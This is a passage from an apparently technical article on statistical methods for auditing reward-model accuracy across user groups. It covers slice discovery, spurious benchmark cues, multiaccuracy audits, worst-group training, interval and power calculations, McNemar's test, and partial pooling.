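Here v is the vector, and e is 1 if the reward model ranked the pair wrongly and 0 if it ranked the pair correctly. When λ is zero, the clusters depend only on content. When λ is very large, they separate the errors from the correct rankings but don't help explain the errors. Useful values lie in between and produce clusters of similar examples with an unusually high error rate.

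The choice of vectors determines what the search can find. Vectors that represent the prompt tend to reveal difficult topics. The difference between the vectors of the preferred and rejected responses is more likely to reveal features such as length or tone. A person or language model then describes each suspicious cluster in words, and the evaluator applies that description as a rule to new data. This last step often fails because a cluster can mix unrelated examples.

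Some human guidance during the search can help. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-5 wrongly answering that Montreal is further north than London and that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. These errors suggest that the model may associate cold places with the north. In the paper's method, a person labels a few examples as inside or outside such a slice. A program learns from these labels, requests a label for another example, often the one whose classification is least certain, and repeats this until it has made a fixed number of requests. The result is a function that classifies new examples as inside or outside the slice.

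Zhang and colleagues tested the method on online comments labelled for toxicity. A few hundred labels were enough to recognise slices such as comments about women or Christians. A slice based on "disagree" reactions was harder, but their best version sorted 85.8% of the comments correctly using 250 of the 12,504 available labels. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare slices, because a program that never assigned a comment to a slice containing 2% of them would still be 98% accurate. The experiment did not involve a reward model. It also used slices that people had already defined, so it shows that the method can reduce labelling work, but not that it can discover unknown failures.

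### Why a second set of data is needed

A search through many slices will find some that look bad by chance. Suppose a reward model is exactly 80% accurate everywhere, and an evaluator measures it on 100 slices of 50 pairs each. On the worst slice, the model will score about 65% on average. On another 50 pairs from that slice, it will probably score about 80%. If its true accuracy on the slice were 65%, it would usually score close to 65% again.

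The evaluator should therefore search one part of the data, write down the rule that defines each suspicious slice, and apply the rules unchanged to the other part. The evaluator should report the accuracy from the second part, because the search biases the accuracy measured on the first part even when the failure is real. Statistical corrections for multiple testing reduce false alarms but don't remove this bias.

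All responses to the same prompt should go into the same part. Otherwise, a quirk of one prompt can appear in both parts and look like a confirmed pattern.

### Patterns in *RewardBench 2*

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated both the search and the second test. GPT-4o read batches of examples without their labels and suggested superficial patterns, each as a line of code that returns true or false. A second language model checked whether the code matched the description. The researchers then removed near-duplicates, used 70% of the data to test whether each pattern was associated with a label, and retested the significant patterns on the other 30%.

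In a dataset of online comments, people had labelled eight demographic identities. The search did not use those labels, but the patterns that passed included words for six of the identities, all except "male" and "female". When the researchers retrained a toxicity classifier on groups built from the patterns, its accuracy on the worst combination of identity and toxicity label rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as an earlier study achieved with groups labelled by hand. Slices found this way can therefore partly replace demographic labels, at least when the text mentions the group.

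Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on each subset of *RewardBench 2*. The odds ratio in the table compares the odds that a response is preferred (or rejected) when the pattern is present with the odds when it is absent:

| Subset | Significant patterns | Example | More often | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 163 | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Safety | 61 | Words such as "sorry" | Preferred | 25.5 |
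| Mathematics | 4 | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 |
| Factuality | 3 | Section headings | Preferred | 2.8 |
| Ties | 195 | Names of Harry Potter houses | Preferred | 3.6 |
| Precise instructions | 0 | None | | |

These are patterns in the benchmark, since the test didn't use a reward model. They show how a reward model could score well for the wrong reason. One that penalised length would be more accurate on staying on topic, and one that favoured apologies would be more accurate on safety. An evaluator could check whether a particular model does this by measuring its accuracy where the cue favours the wrong response, such as on safety prompts where the preferred response doesn't apologise.

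Large odds ratios can also make a pattern look more useful than it is. In the test of staying on topic, 82% of the responses with more than 300 words were rejected. But each prompt has three rejected responses and one good one, so about 75% of all responses would be rejected if the researchers counted each separately.

The Harry Potter pattern is a warning because it passed both tests. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute it to noise in the labels for one topic. Alternatively, a question may have asked for the name of a house, and the names were correct answers. The published split balanced the labels but apparently did not keep responses to the same question together. A new dataset would test such a pattern better than another part of the same one.

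None of the 95 candidate patterns for precise instructions was significant. Ravuru and Srivastava note that this subset may contain no superficial cues, or only cues that their code can't express. It also has only 160 prompts, so the test could have missed weak cues. Even the leading reward models scored poorly on precise instructions, so the lack of significant patterns isn't evidence that they do well there.

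A pattern can also appear in the data without a model relying on it. Ravuru and Srivastava tested for this in ordinary text classifiers by having a language model remove the pattern from a text while preserving its meaning, then checking whether the classifier's prediction changed. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, this check confirmed nine of ten patterns for one classifier but only six for another. In film reviews, words such as "excellent" were strongly associated with positive reviews, but the check confirmed none of the 13 patterns they could test.

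### Features that a reward model favours

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, start from a reward model's scores instead of its errors. They trained a language model to read two responses and name a feature that might explain why one scored higher, such as a friendly tone. Another language model adds the feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the reward model favours the feature, the lower score should rise and the higher one should fall. He, Wu and colleagues used the test results to train the first language model further.

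For one reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3, 48% of the features that the smallest trained explainer named passed the test in both directions, compared with 36% of those that GPT-4o named. More than half still failed in at least one direction, so evaluators should test each feature before relying on it.

From 50 pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six suspicious features: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's situation, adding related topics, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. In an example of precise uncertainty, the original answer predicts an accuracy of around 70%, and the edited one adds "roughly 80–90% confidence". The prompt gives no basis for that figure, so a reward model should not score the edited answer higher.

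RM-Mistral also favoured direct answers and solutions in ordered steps, which often help, so a favoured feature isn't necessarily a fault. The evaluator can test a feature by building a slice from pairs in which the worse response has more of it. Low accuracy on that slice would show that the preference leads to errors.

He and colleagues tested the suspicious features by retraining RM-Mistral on pairs in which they had added one of them to the rejected response. Its score on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to misleading responses, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement came from additional training. The targeted data had a larger advantage on JudgeBiasBench, a second test of bias, where the model scored 74.5%, compared with 70.1% with ordinary data. These results suggest that the features mattered but don't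 show how much each one contributed.

### Auditing every group that a simple rule can define

A reward model can be equally accurate for every group defined by a single attribute, such as age or gender, but much less accurate for some combinations of attributes. Suppose younger women, older women, younger men and older men each supply a quarter of the data. If accuracy is 95% for older women and younger men but 65% for the other two combinations, it is 80% for women, men, younger people and older people alike. Kearns, Neel and colleagues named this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017). *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites later experiments in which common methods for making classifiers fairer often satisfied the fairness condition for single attributes but not for combinations.

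Kearns and colleagues require similar results for every group that a chosen set of rules can define. They wrote their conditions for yes-or-no decisions, but the same idea applies to pairwise accuracy. For every group g, the evaluator requires

(share of the data in g) × |accuracy in g − overall accuracy| ≤ γ

where γ is a limit chosen in advance. Multiplying by the group's share stops tiny groups from dominating the audit through chance, but it can also make a severe failure look minor. In a group with 2% of the data and 40% accuracy, when the overall accuracy is 91%, the product is about one percentage point. A group with half the data and accuracy only two points below average gets the same result. An evaluator should therefore report the gap itself as well.

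If a group can be defined by requiring any subset of the yes-or-no attributes, each added attribute doubles the number of groups, and 18 attributes give 262,144. Instead of checking each group, the evaluator can train a simple model to predict errors from the attributes, because a rule that predicts errors well picks out a group with a high error rate. Kearns and colleagues proved that a fast method for finding the worst group in every dataset is unlikely to exist, even for simple kinds of rules. But their results also imply that standard learning methods can audit any dataset on which they can solve the corresponding prediction problem. They demonstrated this on crime data with 18 protected attributes.

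The rules that define slices have to be simple because complex rules could pick out exactly the model's own mistakes, a group on which any imperfect model has 0% accuracy. Kearns and colleagues describe demanding fairness for such a group as overfitting. With simple rules and enough data, a large gap in the sample is likely to exist in the wider population too.

The original audit needs demographic attributes. An evaluator who lacks them can apply the same search to language, length, topic and other features of the text, but may miss a group that these features don't reveal. When attributes are available, the auditor needs only those attributes, the correct labels and the model's decisions, so an outside auditor could check for gaps without reading anyone's conversations.

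### Optimising for the worst-off share

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use neither attributes nor rules. They were concerned that people whom a system serves badly may stop using it, which leaves even less data about them for the next round of training. A simple version of their approach replaces the average loss in training with

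worst-off loss = average loss over the share α of examples with the highest loss

For a reward model, the loss on a pair is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded preference. The developer chooses a fraction α and trains the model to minimize the average loss on the α fraction of pairs with the highest loss. If α is 10%, no group that supplies at least 10% of the data can have an average loss above this average, whoever its members are. Hashimoto and colleagues minimize a closely related quantity, the worst average loss over all reweightings of the data within a set distance of the original weights.

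Accuracy can't replace the loss in this formula, because any model with an error rate of 10% or more has 0% accuracy on its worst 10% of examples. The method also doesn't describe who is worst off. To find out, an evaluator must read the examples with the highest loss or apply slice discovery to them.

Wrong labels are a more serious problem. Suppose a reward model gives a probability of 95% to the better response in most of 1,000 pairs, for a loss of 0.05 each. In a group with 50 pairs, it gives only 40% to the response people preferred, for a loss of 0.92 each. Another 50 pairs have the wrong response marked as preferred. The model gives 95% to the better response in these too, so its loss on each is 3.0. The worst 10% of pairs then consists of the group and the mislabeled pairs, with the mislabeled pairs supplying 77% of the loss in that 10%. Training on it would push the model mainly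 towards reproducing the wrong labels. If 100 pairs were mislabeled, they would fill the worst 10%, and the group would have no influence on the objective.

Error rates like these are realistic, since native speakers disputed about 6% of the sampled Hindi labels in *M-REWARDBENCH*. Developers can reduce the problem by having people relabel the pairs with the highest loss before training. Searching for simple rules also offers some protection against random labelling mistakes, which rarely follow such rules, but not against systematic ones like those in the bone X-rays, where people had often labelled one disease as normal.

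## How can a small group be measured reliably?

The surest way to measure a small group is to collect more data from it. With 50 preference pairs, a measured accuracy of 80% is uncertain by about 11 percentage points in either direction, and with 400 pairs by about 4. When more data isn't available, paired comparisons and partial pooling make better use of the existing data, though partial pooling can make a truly exceptional group look ordinary.

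### How wide is the interval?

An accuracy measured on n independent pairs varies from sample to sample. If the true accuracy is A, the typical size of this variation is

standard error = √[A(1 − A) / n]

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured value. At 80% accuracy, 50 pairs give a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 points, and an interval of plus or minus 11.1. With 400 pairs, the standard error is 2.0 points and the interval is plus or minus 3.9. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many pairs.

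Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing the standard error and the number of questions with every score. The standard error formula treats the test questions as a random draw from a much larger set, so the resulting confidence interval describes accuracy on that larger set, not just the test questions.

The standard error formula fails in very small samples. If a reward model ranks all 20 pairs in a slice correctly, the estimated standard error is zero, as if 100% accuracy were certain. The Wilson interval, which covers every true accuracy reasonably compatible with the result, runs from 84% to 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared such methods in simulations with right-or-wrong scores. With 15 scores, the Wilson interval contained the true value 95.6% of the time, compared with 69.4% for the bootstrap, a popular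 method that repeatedly resamples the data. With 100 scores, the figures were 94.6% for Wilson and 91.4% for the bootstrap.

When answers are not scored simply as right or wrong, the spread of the scores is also hard to estimate from a few examples. Herlihy and colleagues found that intervals based on each group's own spread missed the true value too often. Intervals based on a spread estimated from all the groups together contained the true value about as often as they should.

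### How many pairs does it take to find a gap?

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a gap of a given size when the gap exists. Suppose a reward model's true accuracies in two groups are p₁ and p₂, and an evaluator has n pairs from each. The standard error of the measured gap is

√{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

The gap is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true gap of exactly that size would pass only about half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. For 80% power, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, since a normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors too low 20% of the time. Setting the true gap equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

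n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To distinguish 80% from 75%, the evaluator needs 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.05², or about 1,090 pairs per group. Larger gaps need far fewer:

| Accuracies compared | Gap | Pairs needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 75% | 5 points | about 1,090 |
| 80% and 70% | 10 points | about 290 |
| 80% and 60% | 20 points | about 80 |

With only 50 pairs per group, a test would detect the five-point gap about 9% of the time. The measured gap would have to exceed 16 points to be significant, so any significant result would be more than three times the true gap or in the wrong direction.

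Collecting more data from everyone else hardly helps. If the small group supplies 50 pairs and the rest of the population supplies 2,000, the true gap must still be about 20 points for the evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

When a group is small, finding no significant difference between it and other groups is weak evidence that they are equal. Herlihy and colleagues found no significant variation between groups in how often a hospital model missed patients who were soon readmitted. Because the intervals were so wide, the researchers concluded that the sample was too small, not that the model worked equally well for everyone.

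### A clinical study that ran out of patients

Even a very large dataset can include too few members of an intersectional group to measure that group reliably. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared two models that predict whether intensive care patients will die in hospital. The test data covered 50,650 admissions. Adu Bonsu measured the difference between the two models' AUCs in each of 158 subgroups, which were specified in advance using attributes such as age, sex, ethnicity and diagnosis.

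Adu Bonsu could calculate the required sample size for 156 of the subgroups, and only 57 of those (36.5%) had adequate power. The share was 75.0% for subgroups defined by one attribute and 31.3% for those defined by two. No subgroup defined by three attributes had enough data.

These figures are for comparing two models within a subgroup, not for comparing groups of patients. Both models scored the same patients, which usually makes a comparison more precise, so comparing groups of patients could require even more data. AUC compares patients who died with patients who survived, so a subgroup with few deaths provides little information even if it has many members.

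The models differed clearly in nine subgroups, but only one of these, the 3,386 patients with a cardiac diagnosis, had adequate statistical power. The study also ranked subgroups by an index that combines disagreement between the models with the death rate. Cardiac patients aged 80 or over ranked highest, but this subgroup of 581 people lacked adequate power. In simulations with 25 patients and no true difference, the procedure still reported a difference 60.6% of the time, so significant results from very small subgroups deserve particular suspicion.

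### When a harm never appears in the sample

Suppose an evaluator reads n randomly chosen conversations from a group and finds no harmful ones. If the true harm rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result at the 95% level satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms, and using ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, gives p ≈ 3/n. With 50 conversations, the true rate could be as high as 6%. Lowering the upper bound to 1% takes 300 conversations, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000.

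Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of Claude conversations. If a group had exactly this rate, a sample of 1,000 of its conversations would contain no such cases 47% of the time. An evaluator who found none could conclude only that the group's rate was probably below 0.3%.

The bound assumes that the judge recognises every harmful conversation. If the judge misses half of them, the bound doubles to about 6/n. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) credits Feng and colleagues with a way to calibrate an imperfect AI judge for this purpose.

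Comparing rare harms between groups takes even more data. An evaluator needs about 2,300 conversations per group to tell a rate of 1% from one of 2% with 80% power. Prompts written to provoke the harm make it more common, which reduces the number needed, but the result no longer shows how often the harm occurs in ordinary use.

### Paired comparisons and McNemar's test

An evaluator can often detect a smaller gap by testing the same items twice. The two tests might use two versions of the same preference pairs, as Mire and colleagues did with dialects, or two reward models on one group's pairs. Here are invented results for 400 preference pairs in two versions:

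| | Right in version B | Wrong in version B |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in version A** | 300 | 28 |
| **Wrong in version A** | 12 | 60 |

The reward model is 82% accurate on version A and 78% accurate on version B. If the evaluator treated these as results from separate samples, the 95% interval for the gap would run from −1.5 to 9.5 points, and the gap would not be significant.

McNemar's test uses only the 40 pairs with different results in the two versions. If the versions were equally hard for the model, each of these pairs would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. With b pairs on one side and c on the other, the test statistic is

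(b − c)² / (b + c) = (28 − 12)² / 40 = 6.4

This is above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. The paired interval for the gap runs from about 0.9 to 7.1 points. When only a few pairs have different results, the evaluator should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly instead of using this approximation.

Pairing works because some items are hard in both tests, and comparing each item with itself removes this shared difficulty. In Miller's notation, the variance of the difference between two average scores is

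[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n

so a positive covariance makes the estimate more precise. The saving can be large. If the two versions give different results for 10% of the pairs, detecting a five-point gap with 80% power takes about 310 pairs, each in both versions, instead of 1,090 separate pairs per version.

This method is suited to checking whether a new reward model is worse than the old one for a particular group. It can't compare two groups that ask different questions, because their questions can't be paired.

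For policies, an evaluator can also reduce noise by sampling several answers to each prompt and averaging their scores. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5. This benefit is limited because more answers to the same prompts do not show how the policy handles other prompts.

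### Repeated prompts and annotators

The calculations above treat every pair as independent, but test sets often contain several pairs from the same prompt or the same person. If m pairs come from each person, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person, then

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

When ρ is zero, every pair counts in full. When ρ is 1, each person counts only once.

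In the PRISM data that *PEBS* used for testing, a group of 14 people would supply about 270 pairs, or 19 each. If results on the same person's pairs had a correlation of only 0.1, the 270 pairs would be worth about 95 independent ones. At an accuracy of 64%, the 95% interval would then run from about 54% to 74%, rather than the 58% to 70% expected if all the pairs were independent.

Clustered standard errors correct for this by measuring how strongly errors correlate within the same prompt or person. Miller calculated them for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. Clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage. Tripling the standard error is like losing eight-ninths of the sample. The standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which translates each question into several languages, but by only 10% on RACE-H, a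 reading test like DROP.

Another method is to resample whole questions instead of individual answers, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does for paraphrases of the same question. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

Treating repeated measurements of the same person as independent can change a study's conclusion as well as its precision. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed the word error rates of five commercial speech recognition systems on 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. When they treated the recordings as independent, they found strong evidence that combinations of race and gender affected the error rate beyond the separate effects of each (p below 0.001). When they first averaged the results for each speaker, the separate effects remained, but the evidence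 for an additional effect of the combination disappeared.

### Oversampling a rare group

If a group supplies 2% of the data, a random sample of 2,000 pairs contains only about 40 from that group. The evaluator could instead draw 400 pairs from the group and 1,600 from everyone else. If the reward model is 40% accurate for the group, this reduces the margin of error for that accuracy from 15 percentage points to 5.

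The overall accuracy then needs reweighting. If the model is 92% accurate for everyone else, the raw average of this sample is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 92% = 81.6%. Weighting the groups by their true shares of 2% and 98% gives about 91%. The overall estimate loses almost no precision, because 1,600 pairs are still plenty for the larger group.

More generally, the evaluator divides each result by the probability of selecting that item:

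estimated average = (1 / N) × sum over sampled items of (score / probability of selection)

where N is the number of items in the whole population. This requires knowing the probabilities. Conversations that reach a reviewer because someone complained are not a random sample, and nobody knows exactly how likely each one was to be selected.

A large sample of complaints can give a precise but wrong answer. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) took users' satisfaction ratings from PRISM, sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others, and analysed the sample as if it were random. The bias persisted as the sample grew, while the intervals became narrower and missed the true value far more often than they should have.

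Evaluators can also decide how much data to collect as results arrive. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a method that concentrates further testing on the prompts and tasks whose results vary most. The analysis has to account for the stopping rule, because repeating an ordinary significance test until the result is significant produces too many false positives.

### Testing many slices

If an evaluator tests 20 independent slices at the 5% level and none has a true gap, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Two common corrections control different kinds of error. Both start with each slice's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one.

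Holm's method limits the probability of any false alarm. The evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. The evaluator reports only the gaps before that point. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps. The evaluator finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and reports the gaps with the k smallest p-values.

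Suppose the five smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, and the others are above 0.05. Without a correction, the evaluator would report five gaps. Holm's method keeps only the first, because 0.001 is below 0.05/20 = 0.0025 but 0.004 is above 0.05/19 ≈ 0.0026. The Benjamini-Hochberg method keeps four, because 0.009 is below 0.05 × 4/20 = 0.01.

Controlling the false discovery rate is reasonable for a first screening, when someone will retest the suspicious slices. Holm's method is better when a single claim could block a release or amount to accusing a developer of discrimination. Either way, the correction must cover every slice the evaluator examined. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies the correction to all comparisons so users can't correct for only the ones they report.

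Correcting for multiple comparisons also reduces power. Testing one of 20 slices at Holm's strictest threshold nearly doubles the sample needed to tell 80% from 75%, from about 1,090 pairs per group to about 2,080. This is a good reason to test a short list of important slices instead of every possible slice.

### Why the worst slice looks too bad

The lowest of many measured accuracies is usually too low, even when the evaluator chose the slices in advance instead of searching for them.

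Suppose a reward model is exactly 80% accurate in each of 20 slices of 50 pairs. The standard error in each slice is 5.7 points, and the lowest of 20 values from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors below the mean. The expected worst-slice score is therefore

80 − 1.87 × 5.7 ≈ 69%

With 400 pairs per slice, the worst-slice score would be about 76%. A developer could raise the score by seven points just by using a larger test set, and could lower it by dividing the data into more slices. Worst-slice scores from tests with different slices aren't comparable.

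To judge the worst slice's score, the evaluator can calculate or simulate how low it would be if every slice had the average accuracy. In this example, at least one slice would score 60% or lower only about 2% of the time. A worst score of 60% would therefore be good evidence of a real difference, but 69% would not.

Rankings of slices can also change from one sample to another. In the clinical study, Adu Bonsu compared the ranking of the subgroups in the test data with their ranking in separate validation data and found almost no agreement (a rank correlation of 0.032). Part of the mismatch may be due to the measures used, because the first ranking was based partly on the death rate and the second only on the gap between models. The result is still a good reason to check the order of small slices on new data before acting on it.

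### Partial pooling step by step

Measuring each group separately gives noisy estimates, while using the overall average for every group ignores real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise that combines each group's own result with information from the other groups. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) notes that partial pooling changes the estimates themselves, unlike corrections for multiple testing.

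The simplest version has three steps. First, the evaluator measures each group's accuracy and the average across groups. The second step is to estimate how much the true accuracies vary, by subtracting the variance that sampling error would produce from the variance of the measured accuracies. The evaluator then moves each group's result towards the average:

pooled estimate = w × group's own accuracy + (1 − w) × average accuracy

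w = variance of true accuracies / (variance of true accuracies + group's sampling variance)

Suppose the average is 80%, and one group scores 60% on 25 pairs. The standard error for 25 pairs is about 8 points, so the sampling variance is 64. If the measured accuracies of groups this size have a standard deviation of 9.4 points, their variance is about 89, which leaves 25 for true differences. The weight is then

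w = 25 / (25 + 64) = 0.28

and the pooled estimate is 0.28 × 60% + 0.72 × 80%, or about 74%. If the same 60% came from 400 pairs, the sampling variance would be only 4, w would be 0.86, and the estimate would be about 63%.

Pooling also corrects the tendency of the worst slice to look worse than it is. When all slices have the same true accuracy, the estimated variance of true accuracies will usually be close to zero, so pooling moves each slice's estimate most of the way to the average.

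Researchers in other fields use related methods. Van Dusen, Cian and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the efficacy of fixed effect and MAIHDA models in predicting outcomes*, study one such method for students grouped by race, gender and whether their parents went to college. They expect it to help most with small groups, whose own data are least informative.

### Structured regression

The simple formula moves every group's estimate towards the same average, but an evaluator may have reason to expect a particular group to differ from that average. For example, if a reward model is less accurate for older people and for Spanish speakers, it will probably also be less accurate for older Spanish speakers.

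Structured regression, the method of Herlihy and colleagues, uses this information. It starts with the ordinary result for each group and predicts these results from the groups' attributes, such as age, race and gender, and from other averages, such as how often the group's members had been in hospital. Each intersectional group also has a term of its own, so the model can represent a group that does not follow the general pattern. The method chooses the coefficients that minimise

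sum over groups of (prediction − measured result)² / sampling variance + λ × sum of the sizes of the coefficients

If λ is zero, the predictions equal the measured results. If λ is very large, every group gets the same estimate. The evaluator chooses a value in between by cross-validation, which means repeatedly hiding part of the data and checking how well the model predicts it.

For the first test, the researchers trained a model to predict which diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They used 73,988 admissions to US hospitals as the ground truth. They then drew samples of 5,000 and divided each into 32 groups by race, age and gender. Nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 people in a sample. Structured regression was much more accurate than measuring each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its 95% intervals were up to 20% narrower and still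 contained the true value about as often as they should.

Two older, simpler shrinkage methods, one of them essentially the formula above, performed about as well as structured regression. This suggests that much of the improvement came from pooling and less from the additional information about each group. The main advantages of structured regression are that it has a tested way to calculate intervals and can include explanatory variables such as recording length.

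### SureMap

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) models a group's result as a sum of effects. For a group defined by sex and age, these are an effect shared by everyone, one for its sex, one for its age band, and one for the combination. The method estimates how large each kind of effect tends to be, and these sizes determine how much each group's estimate borrows from similar groups. It sets the sizes using Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates the method's error from the same data without the true values.

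SureMap can also combine results from several organisations that use the same model. Each organisation only has to share its group averages and sample sizes, not its users' data. Khodak and colleagues tested the method in five settings:

| Data | Model evaluated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes patients | A predictor of what happens after a hospital stay | More accurate than all the alternatives tested |
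| US census records | Llama 3 70B, predicting income | More accurate than all the alternatives tested |
| Recordings from Common Voice | The speech recogniser Whisper-tiny | About as accurate as a simpler shrinkage method |
| Census records from 50 states and territories | An income predictor trained on California | Error typically halved by sharing data |
| Common Voice recordings in 20 clusters | Whisper-tiny | Error 2 to 3.5 times lower with shared data |

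The last two results compare SureMap with measuring each group separately, using small samples. For the census records, sharing made the estimates more accurate in all but two of the 50 states and territories. Data from one other organisation was enough to beat the methods that used no outside data. Most of the benefit came from the shared effect and the effects of single attributes, so an evaluator may not need a complicated model of how attributes interact.

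Neither Herlihy and colleagues nor Khodak and colleagues tested their method on a reward model. Both methods should in principle work with pairwise accuracy, because it is an average for each group, but Herlihy and colleagues caution that applications in other domains need their own validation. One way to validate the methods here would be to treat each group's accuracy on a large set of labelled preference pairs as the truth, and check how well each method recovers it from a 10% sample.

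### When outside information helps more than pooling

Kawano and colleagues applied that design to other kinds of AI evaluation. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 types of task from about 27 questions each. Measuring each type separately gave a typical error of 8.2 points, and pooling alone barely reduced it. The error fell to 5.9 points when they also used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly and pooled more heavily across tasks in the same benchmark.

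This result differs from that of Herlihy and colleagues, who found a large benefit from simple pooling. A likely reason is that the task types really differed a lot. When true differences are large compared with sampling error, w is close to 1 and pooling changes little.

In the second experiment, the researchers used 68,371 satisfaction ratings from PRISM, on a scale from 1 to 100. They divided the ratings into 63 combinations of language model and conversation type, and used 10% of them to estimate the average for each combination. GPT-5-nano also predicted every rating. An evaluator can combine such predictions with a smaller number of human ratings as follows:

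estimate = average prediction for all items + average of (human rating − prediction) for the rated items

The second term corrects a judge that is consistently too generous or too harsh. Using the judge's predictions, conversation features and pooling reduced the typical error from 2.5 points to 1.5. In the quarter of combinations where the ordinary estimates were least precise, the average interval shrank from 15 points to 7. These combinations also had the lowest satisfaction, so the extra precision was most useful there.

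This formula can increase the error when the predictions are poor. It raised the typical error from 8.2 points to over 10 when the researchers used a single weak model's answers to predict phi-4's results. Weighting the predictions by how well they matched the known results prevented this increase. These experiments are closer to policy evaluation than Herlihy and colleagues' hospital data, but they did not measure a reward model's accuracy either.

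### When pooling hides a real failure

Partial pooling makes estimates more accurate on average by making unusual groups look less unusual. In the example with 25 pairs, suppose the group's true accuracy is 60%. The pooled estimate would still average about 74%, and the interval from a typical result would run from about 66% to 83%, which excludes the true value. Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that their method is biased "towards *less disparity*" and could lead to overly optimistic conclusions about fairness.

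*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) examined this trade-off in a simulation of educational test scores. It compared a method that pulls estimates strongly towards the overall mean with one that borrows more selectively. These were the average errors when the groups truly differed:

| Average group size | Strong pull | Selective borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 8.49 | 22.26 |
| Over 3 and up to 10 | 5.55 | 11.27 |
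| Over 10 and up to 30 | 8.74 | 7.78 |
| Over 30 | 6.42 | 5.21 |

The strong pull was much better for tiny groups but worse for groups with more than about ten members. The paper attributes the advantage in tiny groups largely to the simulation, which had placed their true means near the overall mean. A tiny group whose true mean was far from the overall mean would not have benefited in the same way.

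An evaluator should therefore publish the ordinary estimate beside the pooled one, with the sample size and an interval for each. A large difference between the two is a reason to collect more data. If the group in the example scored 60% on 100 pairs instead of 25, the pooled estimate would fall from 74% to about 68%. If three of a group's 25 conversations contain dangerous medical advice, pooling may lower the estimated rate of severe failures, but someone should still read all three conversations.

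## When does a gap between groups show a fault in the model?

A gap in accuracy shows a fault in the reward model if a better model, given the same information, could have narrowed the gap by doing better for the lower-scoring group. A gap can also arise because one group's pairs are harder or its members disagree with each other more, and then even the best possible reward model would be less accurate for that group. Equal accuracy doesn't rule out a fault. If two groups want different things, more accurate prediction doesn't determine whose preferences the policy should follow.

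### Why the best possible predictor can have a gap

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for models that predict yes-or-no outcomes. It considers an ideal predictor that outputs the true probability of the outcome given its inputs, so more data could not improve it. Even this predictor is not guaranteed to perform equally across groups in any of the situations the paper examines.

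A reward model can be less accurate for one group than for another without making any avoidable mistakes. Suppose 95% of people agree on which response is better in "easy" preference pairs, but only 65% agree in "hard" ones. The best possible reward model always scores the more popular response higher, so it matches 95% of the labels on easy pairs and 65% on hard pairs. It will therefore be less accurate for a group with more hard pairs.

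Equal accuracy can hide a fault in the same way. Suppose a reward model matches the ideal model on group A, where 20% of pairs are hard. Its accuracy for A is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 65% = 89%. In group B, only 10% of pairs are hard, but the reward model is three points below the ideal on both easy and hard pairs. Its accuracy for B is 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 62%, which is also 89%.

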